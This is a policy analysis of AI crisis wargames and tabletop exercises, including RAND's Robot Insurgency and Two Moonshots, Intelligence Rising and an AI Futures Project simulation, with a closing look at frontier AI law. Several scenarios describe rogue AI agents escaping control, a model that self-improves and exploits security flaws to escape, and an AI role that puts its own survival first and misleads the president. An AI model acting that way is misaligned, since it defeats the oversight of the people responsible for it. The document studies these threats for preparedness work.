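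But the scenario starts after the agents have escaped, and this shaped what the players asked for. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks, none of which would stop a developer from losing control of its agents. Exercise Cygnus had a similar gap. Some proposals for prevention come from work that did not involve an exercise. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments protect model weights, and that governments and developers build stronger safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start.

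### Why the best responses excluded one another

In turn 1, the players' preferred response depended largely on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war. The United States would have to mobilise its forces to respond forcefully and prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the president might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting alone, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

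The players did not think a president could do all of this at once. It would be very hard to mobilise rapidly against China while asking it to cooperate closely against a rogue AI. The last column of the table extends their reasoning to cases in which they blame the wrong party.

| Whom the players blame | What they would do about China | What could happen if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Mobilise against it | The agents keep spreading while two governments prepare for war |
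| Terrorists | Invite it into a coalition | If China was the attacker, it learns what the investigators know |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Work with it to lock down networks | If China was the attacker, it gains time and learns about American defences |

This is why players in all four runs wanted the government to invest in faster attribution of AI-enabled attacks. Faster attribution would help only if the evidence were also strong enough to change the decision. Suppose a president thinks that mobilising against an innocent China would do three times as much damage as cooperating with a guilty one. She should then mobilise only if she is more than 75% sure that China is responsible, because at 75%, a 25% chance of the larger mistake is as bad as a 75% chance of the smaller one. If an investigation raises her confidence from 40% to 60%, she should still cooperate, however quickly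 it reports. A fast but mistaken answer could be worse than none, as it might have been if the United States had acted on its early suspicion that Iraq was behind Solar Sunrise.

The players were also under pressure not to wait. In every run they worried about further attacks, and they said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of six sessions of another RAND scenario, describes similar behaviour. In that scenario, Cyber Surprise, China has built an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in software. As it repairs flaws that American intelligence had been exploiting, the Americans lose access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and the evidence points to China but doesn't prove its guilt. Many players wanted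 to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared.

The shrinking access gave the Cyber Surprise players a separate reason to hurry, so their behaviour does not isolate how people react to an unknown culprit. Still, both scenarios suggest that a president may act before investigators finish, in which case a correct answer a week later would be of little use for the first decision.

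Investigators could find out who built the agents and still not know whether the attack was deliberate, because a system that belongs to the Chinese state might have escaped from its operators, a possibility the Cyber Surprise players also had to consider. Smith and colleagues therefore treat origin and intent as separate matters to investigate. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts cyber scenarios in a similar way, by whether somebody intended the outcome, whether the AI acted without human approval, and how many people have access to the capability.

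Even if investigators rule out every human attacker, the response may depend on how control was lost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes measures like circuit breakers for accidental cases, such as AI systems that interact too fast for people to oversee, and escalating countermeasures for an AI that deliberately undermines human control. Even in turn 2, the Robot Insurgency players could not tell which response they needed because they did not know the agents' motives.

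The players may have overstated the conflict between their options. They asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, and also for a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, to discuss the risk of a rogue AI. A government can do both if its military preparations are limited enough for Beijing to keep talking. Full mobilisation and deep cooperation do conflict, but a president could delay choosing between them for a day or two if she accepted the risk of another attack in the meantime.

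### Measures that help whoever is responsible

The players also looked for no-regret measures, which they could take before anyone had identified the culprit. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications. They also wanted to isolate data centres that might be compromised and to plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

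A no-regret measure makes sense whoever is responsible, but it can still do harm. Protecting a water utility's computers is hard to regret, but isolating a data centre on suspicion could cut off a hospital from its records. Isolating data centres could also hamper the defence. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against such attacks would probably require AI, and they wanted a plan for continuing to develop it during the crisis, which would take working data centres. The players recognised part of this problem, since they asked for estimates of how emergency measures would affect the economy and society.

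In all four runs, players wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but they doubted that the government could do so. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. To decide which infrastructure to take offline first, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. The list names whole sectors, and the players wanted more detail about what was at risk within them.

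A targeted shutdown would therefore take a lot of preparation. Officials would need to know which machines are in use and have contacts at the companies that make and run them, including foreign ones. The off switches would also have to work after an attacker had taken over the software, and some players thought they would have to be physically built into the machines. Two groups discussed such switches while backcasting and raised concerns about security and civil rights. If officials can stop every delivery van in a city remotely, a hacker may be able to do the same. A physical switch on each van reduces that danger, but someone then has to reach the van to use it.

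Some American politicians want to go further and require a kill switch on advanced AI. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, such proposals have support in both parties and from some companies, but experts question whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. The Robot Insurgency players' request looks more practical, because vehicles and robots are physical objects with known manufacturers, while software can be copied.

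### What to ask of the public

Two of the four groups discussed how the public would react. In turn 1, they mainly wanted to prevent panic. In turn 2, neither group reached a consensus on what people should do. Some players wanted something like civil defence, in which citizens might even destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. Both groups agreed that the government would need effective messages.

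They could not have written those messages without settling the disagreement. In the attack case, a minister speaking on television that evening has to tell people whether to stay away from parked delivery vans or disable them. She might ask people to switch off their own machines and leave everyone else's alone. That would stop some privately owned cars but none of the vans, so players who favoured civil defence might consider it too weak.

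### Viral Uplift

In RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists.

The main disputes were about policy. Players debated whether AI was a "force multiplier", which makes existing threats more effective, or a "game changer", and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. The answer to the first question affects the second. If AI mainly helps states that already have weapons laboratories, intelligence services can watch those states. If it lets small groups do what only states could do before, there may be too many possible attackers to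 watch, and the case for restricting models is stronger. But restrictions could slow medical research, and the players saw a tension between security and scientific and commercial progress. They also disagreed about the thresholds for deterrence and escalation.

Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This is worth doing in almost any case, because health authorities could use the same monitoring to detect a natural outbreak. Such monitoring would not reveal who was building a weapon before anyone fell ill, and players also asked for more intelligence work and monitoring of how such weapons spread.

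International institutions may not be able to fill that gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, held a tabletop exercise on AI and biological risk with senior international leaders at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. In its report, NTI describes the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, as lacking the capabilities and agility to manage the danger (NTI, 2025).

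### Three European cabinets

Robot Insurgency begins with 26 deaths, so its players did not have to ask whether they were facing an emergency. That question was open for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France who took part in an exercise RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. RAND did not mention any deaths in the scenario when it published the findings in July 2026.

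The officials had no agreed threshold at which such attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand would save that time, but officials would have to decide what to count. With a threshold based only on deaths, they might have waited while attacks disrupted hospitals and banks, while one based on the number of attacks might let ordinary cybercrime trigger an emergency every month. The attack case is a poor test of a threshold because forty deaths in a day would exceed almost any of them, so an organiser who wants to test one should begin with a smaller incident, such as two unexplained crashes and a short power cut.

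The officials also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves. They depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and the developer had reasons to downplay the risks. They saw public funding and procurement as a way to get more information. But in the scenario, government support made it harder to act, because restricting FlowGPT meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the state had promoted.

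In turn 2, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download it. The government lost the leverage it had in turn 1 because criminals no longer needed FlowGPT. Participants in the attack case would face the same problem if the agents ran on a downloaded model.

Some of the officials' problems resembled those in Robot Insurgency. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so officials could not decide what to protect first. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They got somewhat further than the American players on public communication, preferring to give specific, practical information to the people and organisations most at risk rather than issue broad warnings or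 stay silent.

AI companies rehearse for such crises in private. Ya Libnan reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the companies' planning concerns how to educate members of Congress and influence the laws that might follow. An exercise held jointly with governments would be more useful to officials, who could learn from a simulated crisis which questions a company would answer and how long it would take.

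### Loss of control across 26 games

RAND has also pooled results from five scenarios in a synthesis on loss of control, which covers 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Two scenarios were about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The other three were Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. RAND gathered the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players considered important for a period in which technical control, economic stability and social legitimacy might collapse. Robot Insurgency is not among the five scenarios, so they offer a check on whether its results came from one particular story, though only a partial one because the same organisation designed all six.

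Cyber Surprise is the closest of the five to Robot Insurgency. Its players struggled with attribution and lacked reliable intelligence about the Chinese system and the progress of comparable American models. They wanted playbooks for protecting infrastructure, managing economic disruption and coordinating with allies.

RAND's three syntheses almost certainly count some of the same games. The loss-of-control synthesis covers 26 games. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26, from April 2025 to May 2026, and both include the Business and Civil Society scenario. The third synthesis covers 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. The loss-of-control synthesis spans that whole period and includes the European energy scenario. The three totals add up to 69, so the number of separate games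 is almost certainly lower. Even 69 is well short of the "hundreds" of simulations mentioned in RAND's *The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, so the syntheses cover only part of what RAND's staff have observed.

### Findings that recur and findings that designers built in

A finding is more convincing if players reach it in several different scenarios and the designers did not put it there. Slow attribution meets the first condition, since it came up in Robot Insurgency, in Cyber Surprise and in the seven sessions described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. In Societal Warfare, China exploits American anger about AI safety and lost jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players had trouble telling protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart in time to respond. The designers had put China behind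 the campaign, so attribution can be slow even when there is a human culprit.

But the designers also made the culprit hard to identify. In turn 1 of Robot Insurgency, they withheld who was responsible and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty, so it is not surprising that every group discussed attribution. The players themselves explained why attribution mattered, by showing that blaming China and blaming a rogue AI led to incompatible responses.

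There is better evidence that governments need to be able to assess AI systems independently. Robot Insurgency players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and the European officials wanted their own technical capacity. RAND makes a similar recommendation after its economic games, in which players worried mainly about lost jobs, falling tax revenue and the power of AI companies. These situations have little in common except that the companies know much more about their systems than the government does.

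| Finding | Where it came up | What the designers had built in |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution is too slow | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare | A culprit who is hard to identify |
| Governments need to assess AI independently | Robot Insurgency, the European exercises, the economic games | In Europe, a developer whose account nobody could check |
| Governments need more playbooks | All of these exercises except, explicitly, the European ones | A research question about which playbooks players need |
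| The United States must cooperate with China | Robot Insurgency, turn 2 | Agents that threaten every country |
| Leverage over one developer is not enough | The European exercises, turn 2 | An equally capable open-weight competitor |
| Disease surveillance is the top priority | Viral Uplift | A virus that has already caused a pandemic |

The demand for playbooks is especially weak evidence because the note-takers count even implied requests, which almost guarantees a long list. RAND would learn more if it gave players an existing plan and they found it was enough.

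Findings that designers built into an exercise can still be useful, because they show what follows from an assumption. If uncontrolled agents threatened every country, the United States would probably need China's help, but the exercise gives no evidence that a real crisis would involve such a threat.

### What the players' wishes can prove

RAND had no control group for Robot Insurgency. Another set of officials could have read a two-page description of the attack and listed what they would need, without playing roles or meeting. If their list had been much the same as the players', the exercise would have added little beyond the reading. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between runs, so differences between groups may come from the players or from the changes.

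Small changes to an exercise can greatly affect its outcome. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a wargame in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after the organisers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. The organisers ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have established the cause, and human players might have reacted differently. They note that few runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming because resources are limited.

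RAND's analysts coded the notes on sessions they had watched themselves, and other analysts might have picked out different judgments. For the economic synthesis, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and reviewed the results. Although such a tool can apply the same categories to all 26 games, it cannot recover arguments missing from the notes.

The players probably also knew what interested the designers. RAND called the series "Day After AGI", and many of the people it invited already had an interest in AI. Smith and colleagues acknowledge choosing to "lean into" loss of control. Some of the money came from donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who also support other work on catastrophic AI risk, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Players in turn 1 may therefore have taken the possibility of a rogue AI more seriously than a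 real cabinet would on the first night. A real cabinet might blame China sooner, which would make the players' central worry more pressing.

The players also did not have to pay for the capabilities they requested, or choose between faster attribution and other measures such as backup pumps for water utilities. RAND did not compare groups with and without fast attribution. The priority of faster attribution depends on its cost, how often it would be right and whether the answer would come before the president had to decide, and the exercises measured none of these. The argument that mobilising against China would rule out close cooperation with it is stronger, because officials can check it against their own plans without knowing how many players agreed.

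## Exercises on companies that reach AGI first

In Robot Insurgency, the agents that attack Los Angeles belong to nobody. In Two Moonshots, another of RAND's Day After exercises, the system instead belongs to an American company that says it has built AGI and wants the government's help. In some longer games, people play the companies as well as the governments, so a company can decide during play whether to release a system. Both kinds of exercise are relevant to a company deploying AGI alone, but neither reproduces that case.

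### Two Moonshots

RAND ran Two Moonshots six times and published the results in October 2025. In turn 1, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American AI company passes a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, then asks for direct government support. The players again advise the president, so no player represents the company.

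The company in Two Moonshots seeks the government's support and does not deploy anything against its wishes. Officials can ask for something in return for that support, such as a week of testing by government engineers. Players therefore don't have to find a law that would let the president stop a release, or decide what to do if the company ignores an order, as they would in the deployment case, where the company has asked for nothing and has set its own release date.

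The exercise tests how officials handle a claim to AGI that they cannot check. Smith and colleagues report that players had to judge both China's 12-month timetable and the company's statement about its own system. These claims call for different kinds of evidence. The Chinese programme has barely begun, and even its managers may not know whether a year is enough. The American system exists, so engineers could test it, but a test can only show whether the system passed the threshold, and whether that amounts to AGI depends on the definition.

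Girven lists four needs that came up across the six runs: credible technical verification, workable arrangements for dealing with frontier developers, rapid analysis of AI threats, and the ability to act quickly. Players also discussed what was holding the companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give developers access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

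If a government hands over classified data before its engineers have tested the company's system, it gives up its best bargaining position and cannot take the data back. Loosening energy rules before the tests is less risky, because new power stations would be useful even if the company's claim to have AGI turned out to be false.

### Definition, advantage and time

Players gave different advice largely because they disagreed about how much time the government had. According to Smith and colleagues, this depended on how each player defined AGI. Suppose two advisers accept the same test results. One who takes AGI to mean a system that matches people at every intellectual task may expect it to change the economy over several years, as companies buy it and reorganise their work. That would leave time for hearings and legislation. One who takes it to mean a system that could soon improve itself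 far beyond human ability may think the president has only weeks to act.

Players also disagreed about what would happen to American security if China reached AGI first. Some believed that whoever built AGI first would gain a lead that others could not easily close. They recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Belief in this first-mover advantage also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American developers but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether such an advantage would last and what the leader could do with it.

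The third disagreement was about which danger was worse. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

Suppose that a three-month pause for testing would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 2%, but increase the chance that China reaches AGI first by ten percentage points. An adviser who wants to minimise expected harm should support the pause only if she considers a catastrophe more than about 3.3 times as bad as China arriving first. If she expects China's lead to disappear within a year, she will probably put the ratio far higher than that and support the pause. If she expects China to dominate the world permanently, she may not. Better testing would improve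 estimates of the risk of catastrophe, but not of how long China's lead would last.

The order of turns in RAND's exercise probably made the race with China more prominent. Players heard about the Chinese programme before the company's request, so they already had a reason to see the company as an asset. A group that heard about the company first might have spent longer discussing whether the system was safe. RAND could check this by reversing the two turns for some groups.

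In another RAND study, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race driven by belief in a first-mover advantage is itself a serious danger to the United States. They propose making the country's AI industry more resilient, and compare this with the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country whose missiles can survive a first strike has less reason to fire in haste, and a president who knew that the United States could withstand a rival's temporary lead would likewise have less reason to approve an untested system over a weekend.

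Resilience may be easier to achieve than restraint. In a RAND model of the race, each state weighs the benefits of arriving first against dangers such as an uncontrollable AGI or a war between great powers. The model suggests that states will still have an incentive to accelerate until they create ways to coordinate, based on common knowledge of the risks. For the risks to be common knowledge, each government must understand them, know that the other understands them, and know that the other knows this. The model leaves out much of the real competition, and its conclusions follow from assumptions rather than from watching people play an exercise. But it helps to explain why a player in Two Moonshots could fear AGI and still recommend speeding up.

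### The exercise that nobody seems to have published

No published exercise appears to begin with a company deploying AGI without its government's consent and then have officials decide whether to stop it. Governments may have rehearsed something similar in private. In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that in 2022 he started a planning process for the arrival of AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, and played the two against each other under different circumstances.

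The details are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company defying the government ever came up. Sullivan mainly describes a contest between two states, and a company that ignores the US government would raise different questions. The longer games come closer to the case of a company deploying AGI alone, because a player can refuse to cooperate.

### Intelligence Rising

A group of academics has been developing *Intelligence Rising* since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports that the game usually has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. With more players, the organisers can add Google or another company. Players act as government leaders and company executives. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators,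 told Axios that attempts to make it shorter had not worked. There is an online version, but he finds that its players lose interest or answer their emails.

The teams divide limited resources between making AI more capable and making it safe. A technology tree shows which advances lead to others, and cards and dice help determine what happens. The moderator also decides the consequences of political decisions. In a game in Paris that TIME attended, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

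The 12 players in Paris were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. In the game, successful research had put human-level systems within reach by 2027, but no team spent anything on safety that turn. The moderator warned them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time, even if they avoided war. Later in 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and eventually killed everyone.

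The players decided to deploy, but the rules determined what followed. TIME points out that the organisation behind the game expects extremely powerful AI within a few years and thinks it is very likely to be dangerous, and that both assumptions are built into the rules. The ending is therefore no evidence that a hasty release would kill anyone. We can learn somewhat more from the players' earlier choices. They were informed people who heard an explicit warning, kept racing because they distrusted one another, and released a system they had doubts about. A real chief executive might be more cautious because she would face lawsuits and the prospect of actual deaths, but she would also face pressure from investors and rivals that a player feels only faintly.

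In the 43 games that the facilitators drew on, the companies generally raced each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the designers say they have become more concerned about this over time. Teams made international agreements, which the facilitators consider crucial for avoiding catastrophe, but found them hard to sustain. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, because a team that fails to protect its research can lose its lead to theft.

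The contrast between what companies told governments and what they did internally is directly relevant to the deployment case, where ministers have only the company's own summary of its safety tests. In the game, a moderator can compare each company's safety spending with what it tells the government. To make the same comparison, ministers would need access to the company's records or an employee willing to talk.

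In a race to AGI, a government may care mainly about staying ahead of a foreign rival, while a company also has to beat competitors at home. If ministers order the leading company to wait, it might fall behind a domestic competitor even though the country keeps its lead. The company then has a reason to resist, even if its directors share the government's safety concerns.

The facilitators' evidence is limited because they had helped to build or run the game and noticed what seemed important to them. The game is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as to explore possible futures, and Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hopes players leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A moderator with that aim may be less inclined to rule that a risky release turned out fine. Researchers could estimate this effect by having an outsider who expects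 slower progress moderate some games under the same rules.

Results may also depend on who governs the United States in the game. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the intensity of the race is very sensitive to changes of power there, although teams sometimes prioritized safety when they treated it as part of national security. If so, the 43 games played over four years did not all test the same situation, and a finding about how companies respond to one administration may not hold under the next.

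### The AI Futures Project's exercise

In *AI 2027*, a written scenario by the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, AI systems help to build better AI systems and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one disastrous. The project also runs an exercise in which players start from the same premise of rapid progress and produce their own ending.

Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another the chief of staff, and another the entire AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. Players chose their characters' actions, but the written scenario determined how fast AI's abilities grew.

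Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, played the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. The resulting AI was not malicious but would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. Adler could wait, bargain or mislead the president, depending on what the other players did. RAND's exercises use prewritten turns and have no such role.

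A human player is an imperfect stand-in for a superhuman system. Adler admits that all his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's. But a human player who has been told to put survival first will look for ways to escape, while a real AI with the same values might not. Rolling dice to choose the AI's values helps with only part of the problem, because someone still had to decide which values were possible and how likely each was.

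According to a participant in two other sessions, the ending depended heavily on a single government. In one session, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, the organisers gave those qualities to China instead, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and fewer ways to put pressure on others, so it had little to offer an American government and a leading company that did not want to stop. One person involved thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. Two sessions are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that a government's worry about AI is of little use unless it has leverage over the leading company.

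The same participant reports events inside a company that a game about governments would miss. The company's safety tests looked for flagrant misbehaviour and failed to detect an AI that sought power within certain ethical limits. During a struggle for control at an American developer, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. In the deployment case, ministers who send an order to the chief executive assume she can carry it out. If the directors are divided, officials may also need to know which engineers can stop the release.

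In the session with a worried China, the public had no access to the leading model at one stage and had access to the most advanced systems at another, but this did not change the outcome much. The company's unreleased model had been far ahead of everyone else's, with almost half of the world's computing power behind it. An order forbidding public release would leave such a system running inside the company. The technology minister in the deployment case already feared that too few people would control it there.

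The exercise and the written scenario are not independent evidence for each other. According to its summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the scenario drew on wargames, trends and expert feedback. A later session may resemble the scenario because the players and the writers started from the same assumptions.

One of those assumptions, that a single company dominates the American race, is especially important for deployment. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives the leading company, OpenBrain, two rivals that are only one month behind as 2027 begins. The safety institute in the worked schedule for the deployment case needs two weeks for a full examination. Waiting for it would use up about 4% of a year's lead, but about half of OpenBrain's. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers that its best model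 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and shuts it down. A company with close rivals would find this harder. The government could reduce the disadvantage of waiting by requiring the same examination of every company, provided that the examiners could handle several systems at once.

### When only governments act

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran a simulation in Washington about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. Participants first heard about research on AI risks. They then received ambiguous intelligence about the incident, and later saw signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible discovery of AGI by China. The roles IST mentions include the CIA, the State Department and China, but not the developer.

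Teams struggled with how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the system, and what national security agencies could lawfully and ethically do. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. No one played the company. Its engineers might have answered some of the questions in minutes, such as whether the system was still running. A company player who stayed silent on her lawyer's advice would have shown the teams a different obstacle. But intelligence agencies may have to work without the company during the first hours, so leaving it out is a reasonable way to practise that stage.

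The incident in the IST simulation is more like the failed stop test in the worked schedule than the announcement of a release. A suspected loss of control is evidence of danger, though uncertain, so it gives officials a stronger reason to act than a company's claim that its product is unusually capable. The company is also more likely to cooperate, since its directors presumably want the system back under control.

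RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how AGI might change relations between states. The game explores how national leaders make decisions about developing AGI and introducing it into their societies while they face economic, military and cultural problems. RAND used it to draw lessons about how nations might behave as they develop and deploy AGI, and about how to design such games. In the deployment scenario, relations between states matter most after Monday morning, when other governments have to decide whether to copy the release, buy access, or treat it as a threat. They may hold the company's home government responsible for a release it never approved. A minister could then spend the first day trying to convince them that her government was not behind it.

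### Whether the release is scripted

| Exercise | Who speaks for the company | What the company can do | How a release comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Nobody | Claim AGI and ask for support, as the designers wrote | There is none |
| *Intelligence Rising* | A team of players | Choose between capability and safety, negotiate with governments, deploy a system | A team decides during play |
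| AI Futures exercise | A player | Test its model and control the computers and instructions | Public access varied during play |
| IST's simulation | No company among the roles IST mentions | Nothing, unless organisers speak for it | There is none, and the suspected incident is scripted |

Scripting the release, as RAND does with its prewritten turns, makes groups easier to compare. But players learn little about why a company would release a system on its own, because the designer has chosen the reason. In *Intelligence Rising*, players make that decision themselves, so observers can see that a team felt pressed by a rival or expected little punishment. However, many games may end without a release in defiance of a government, and those that include one will reach it by different routes, which makes them harder to compare.

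None of the published accounts of these games describes a company defying an order not to deploy AGI, but the structure of *Intelligence Rising* would allow it. The government team would issue the order, the company team would decide whether to obey, and the moderator would rule on what happened next. To rule fairly, the moderator would need to know what a court could order within days and whether the police could enforce it. If the rules let the government win automatically, the company would always obey and the exercise would not test its decision, and if orders had no effect, the government team would soon stop issuing them.

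An exercise could sensibly combine a scripted announcement with open choices for the company afterwards. The company team could release the system on time, delay it, limit it to a few customers, or offer the government a private inspection. Its players would need something to lose whether they released or waited, such as a licence that the government can revoke and a large investment that depends on the launch. Organisers could then change the size of the penalty or the company's lead over its nearest rival and see which change made the company wait.

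### The case for stepping in and the case against it

In RAND's 26 economic and business games, participants repeatedly warned that a few companies controlling transformative AI could come to rival governments in power. The participants included business leaders, former officials and people from civil society. Smith and colleagues report that players feared the companies would resist oversight, capture the political process and concentrate enough wealth to destabilise democracy. If these fears are right, a government that waits may lose the ability to intervene.

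Safety-minded players in Two Moonshots had a different reason to step in. They put the risks to humanity ahead of the American lead, which would justify delaying a system even if its owner had no political ambitions. A company could address this concern by passing a thorough outside examination, but that would not resolve the concern about power, because a system that works perfectly might give its owner more power than one that fails.

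Players who argued against intervention mainly cited competition with China. Those who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage wanted to help American companies move faster, and saw any slowdown as a danger to national security. Players in the economic games added that a country that slowed down could lose ground economically to its competitors. But they also thought that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home. Smith and colleagues report that the players found no easy answer to this.

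Concern about China supports intervention in the deployment case more often than one might expect. It is a reason to build AGI quickly, but the company has already done that by Friday. Offering the system to customers is a separate step that could help foreign rivals, who might buy access through an intermediary and learn from the system's outputs. A minister who cares most about the American lead over China might therefore want the company to keep the system private and share it with the armed forces. The technology minister could reply that the company needs income from customers to pay for its next system, so a long delay would weaken the American effort. To settle the disagreement, they would need someone to examine the company's finances and estimate how soon it needs the money.

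Intervention also carries risks unrelated to China. The aggressive responses that some players of Two Moonshots recommended would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Those players wanted to move fast against a foreign rival, but ministers who seized a company's system over a weekend would also be bypassing those procedures. A few officials might then control AGI with as little public consent as the company had. Requiring a court to review the order within days would reduce this danger while still allowing the government to act first.

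RAND recommends playbooks for managing relations with dominant AI companies, covering actions from information exchange to emergency intervention. In the deployment case, the government could ask for access, then publicly request a delay, then order a short one, all before taking over. But the early steps take time, and a company could deliberately use up the 64 hours in unproductive talks, so a playbook would need a deadline for each step.

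Other organisations might slow a release when a government cannot. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) use published research, interviews and observations from five RAND tabletop exercises to identify what businesses and civil society could do under existing law. They suggest that developers keep a separate function for AI risk, give employees a formal route for raising concerns, and document the argument that a system is safe. Large customers, investors and insurers could reward companies that take these steps by considering safety when they make purchasing and investment decisions.

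Most of these measures take months to arrange, so they would help over the weekend only if companies had adopted them beforehand. A bank whose contract already required an outside safety report could refuse to use the new system on Monday. An insurer could warn the directors that their policy did not cover an unexamined release. The pressure would be weaker if customers feared their competitors would sign up first, and a cloud provider that had invested in the company might not want to delay the launch. An organiser could test how strong this pressure is by adding an insurer, a cloud provider and two competing banks to the deployment case, and keeping the ministers out of the room for the first hour.

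## Present law checked against the two cases

In the worked schedule for the deployment case, the attorney general has to name a law that authorizes any order to the company. A real attorney general would struggle to do so. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI since 2024, but these mostly require companies to publish documents and report accidents. Older emergency laws let officials seize property or halt trade, but legislators wrote them with wars, strikes and floods in mind.

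The attack case doesn't specify a country, so to check American law we assume that the city is Los Angeles, as in Robot Insurgency, and that the attack takes place in December 2026.

### Whether 26 deaths are a catastrophe

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets the state's rules for frontier developers. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53's definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

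Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

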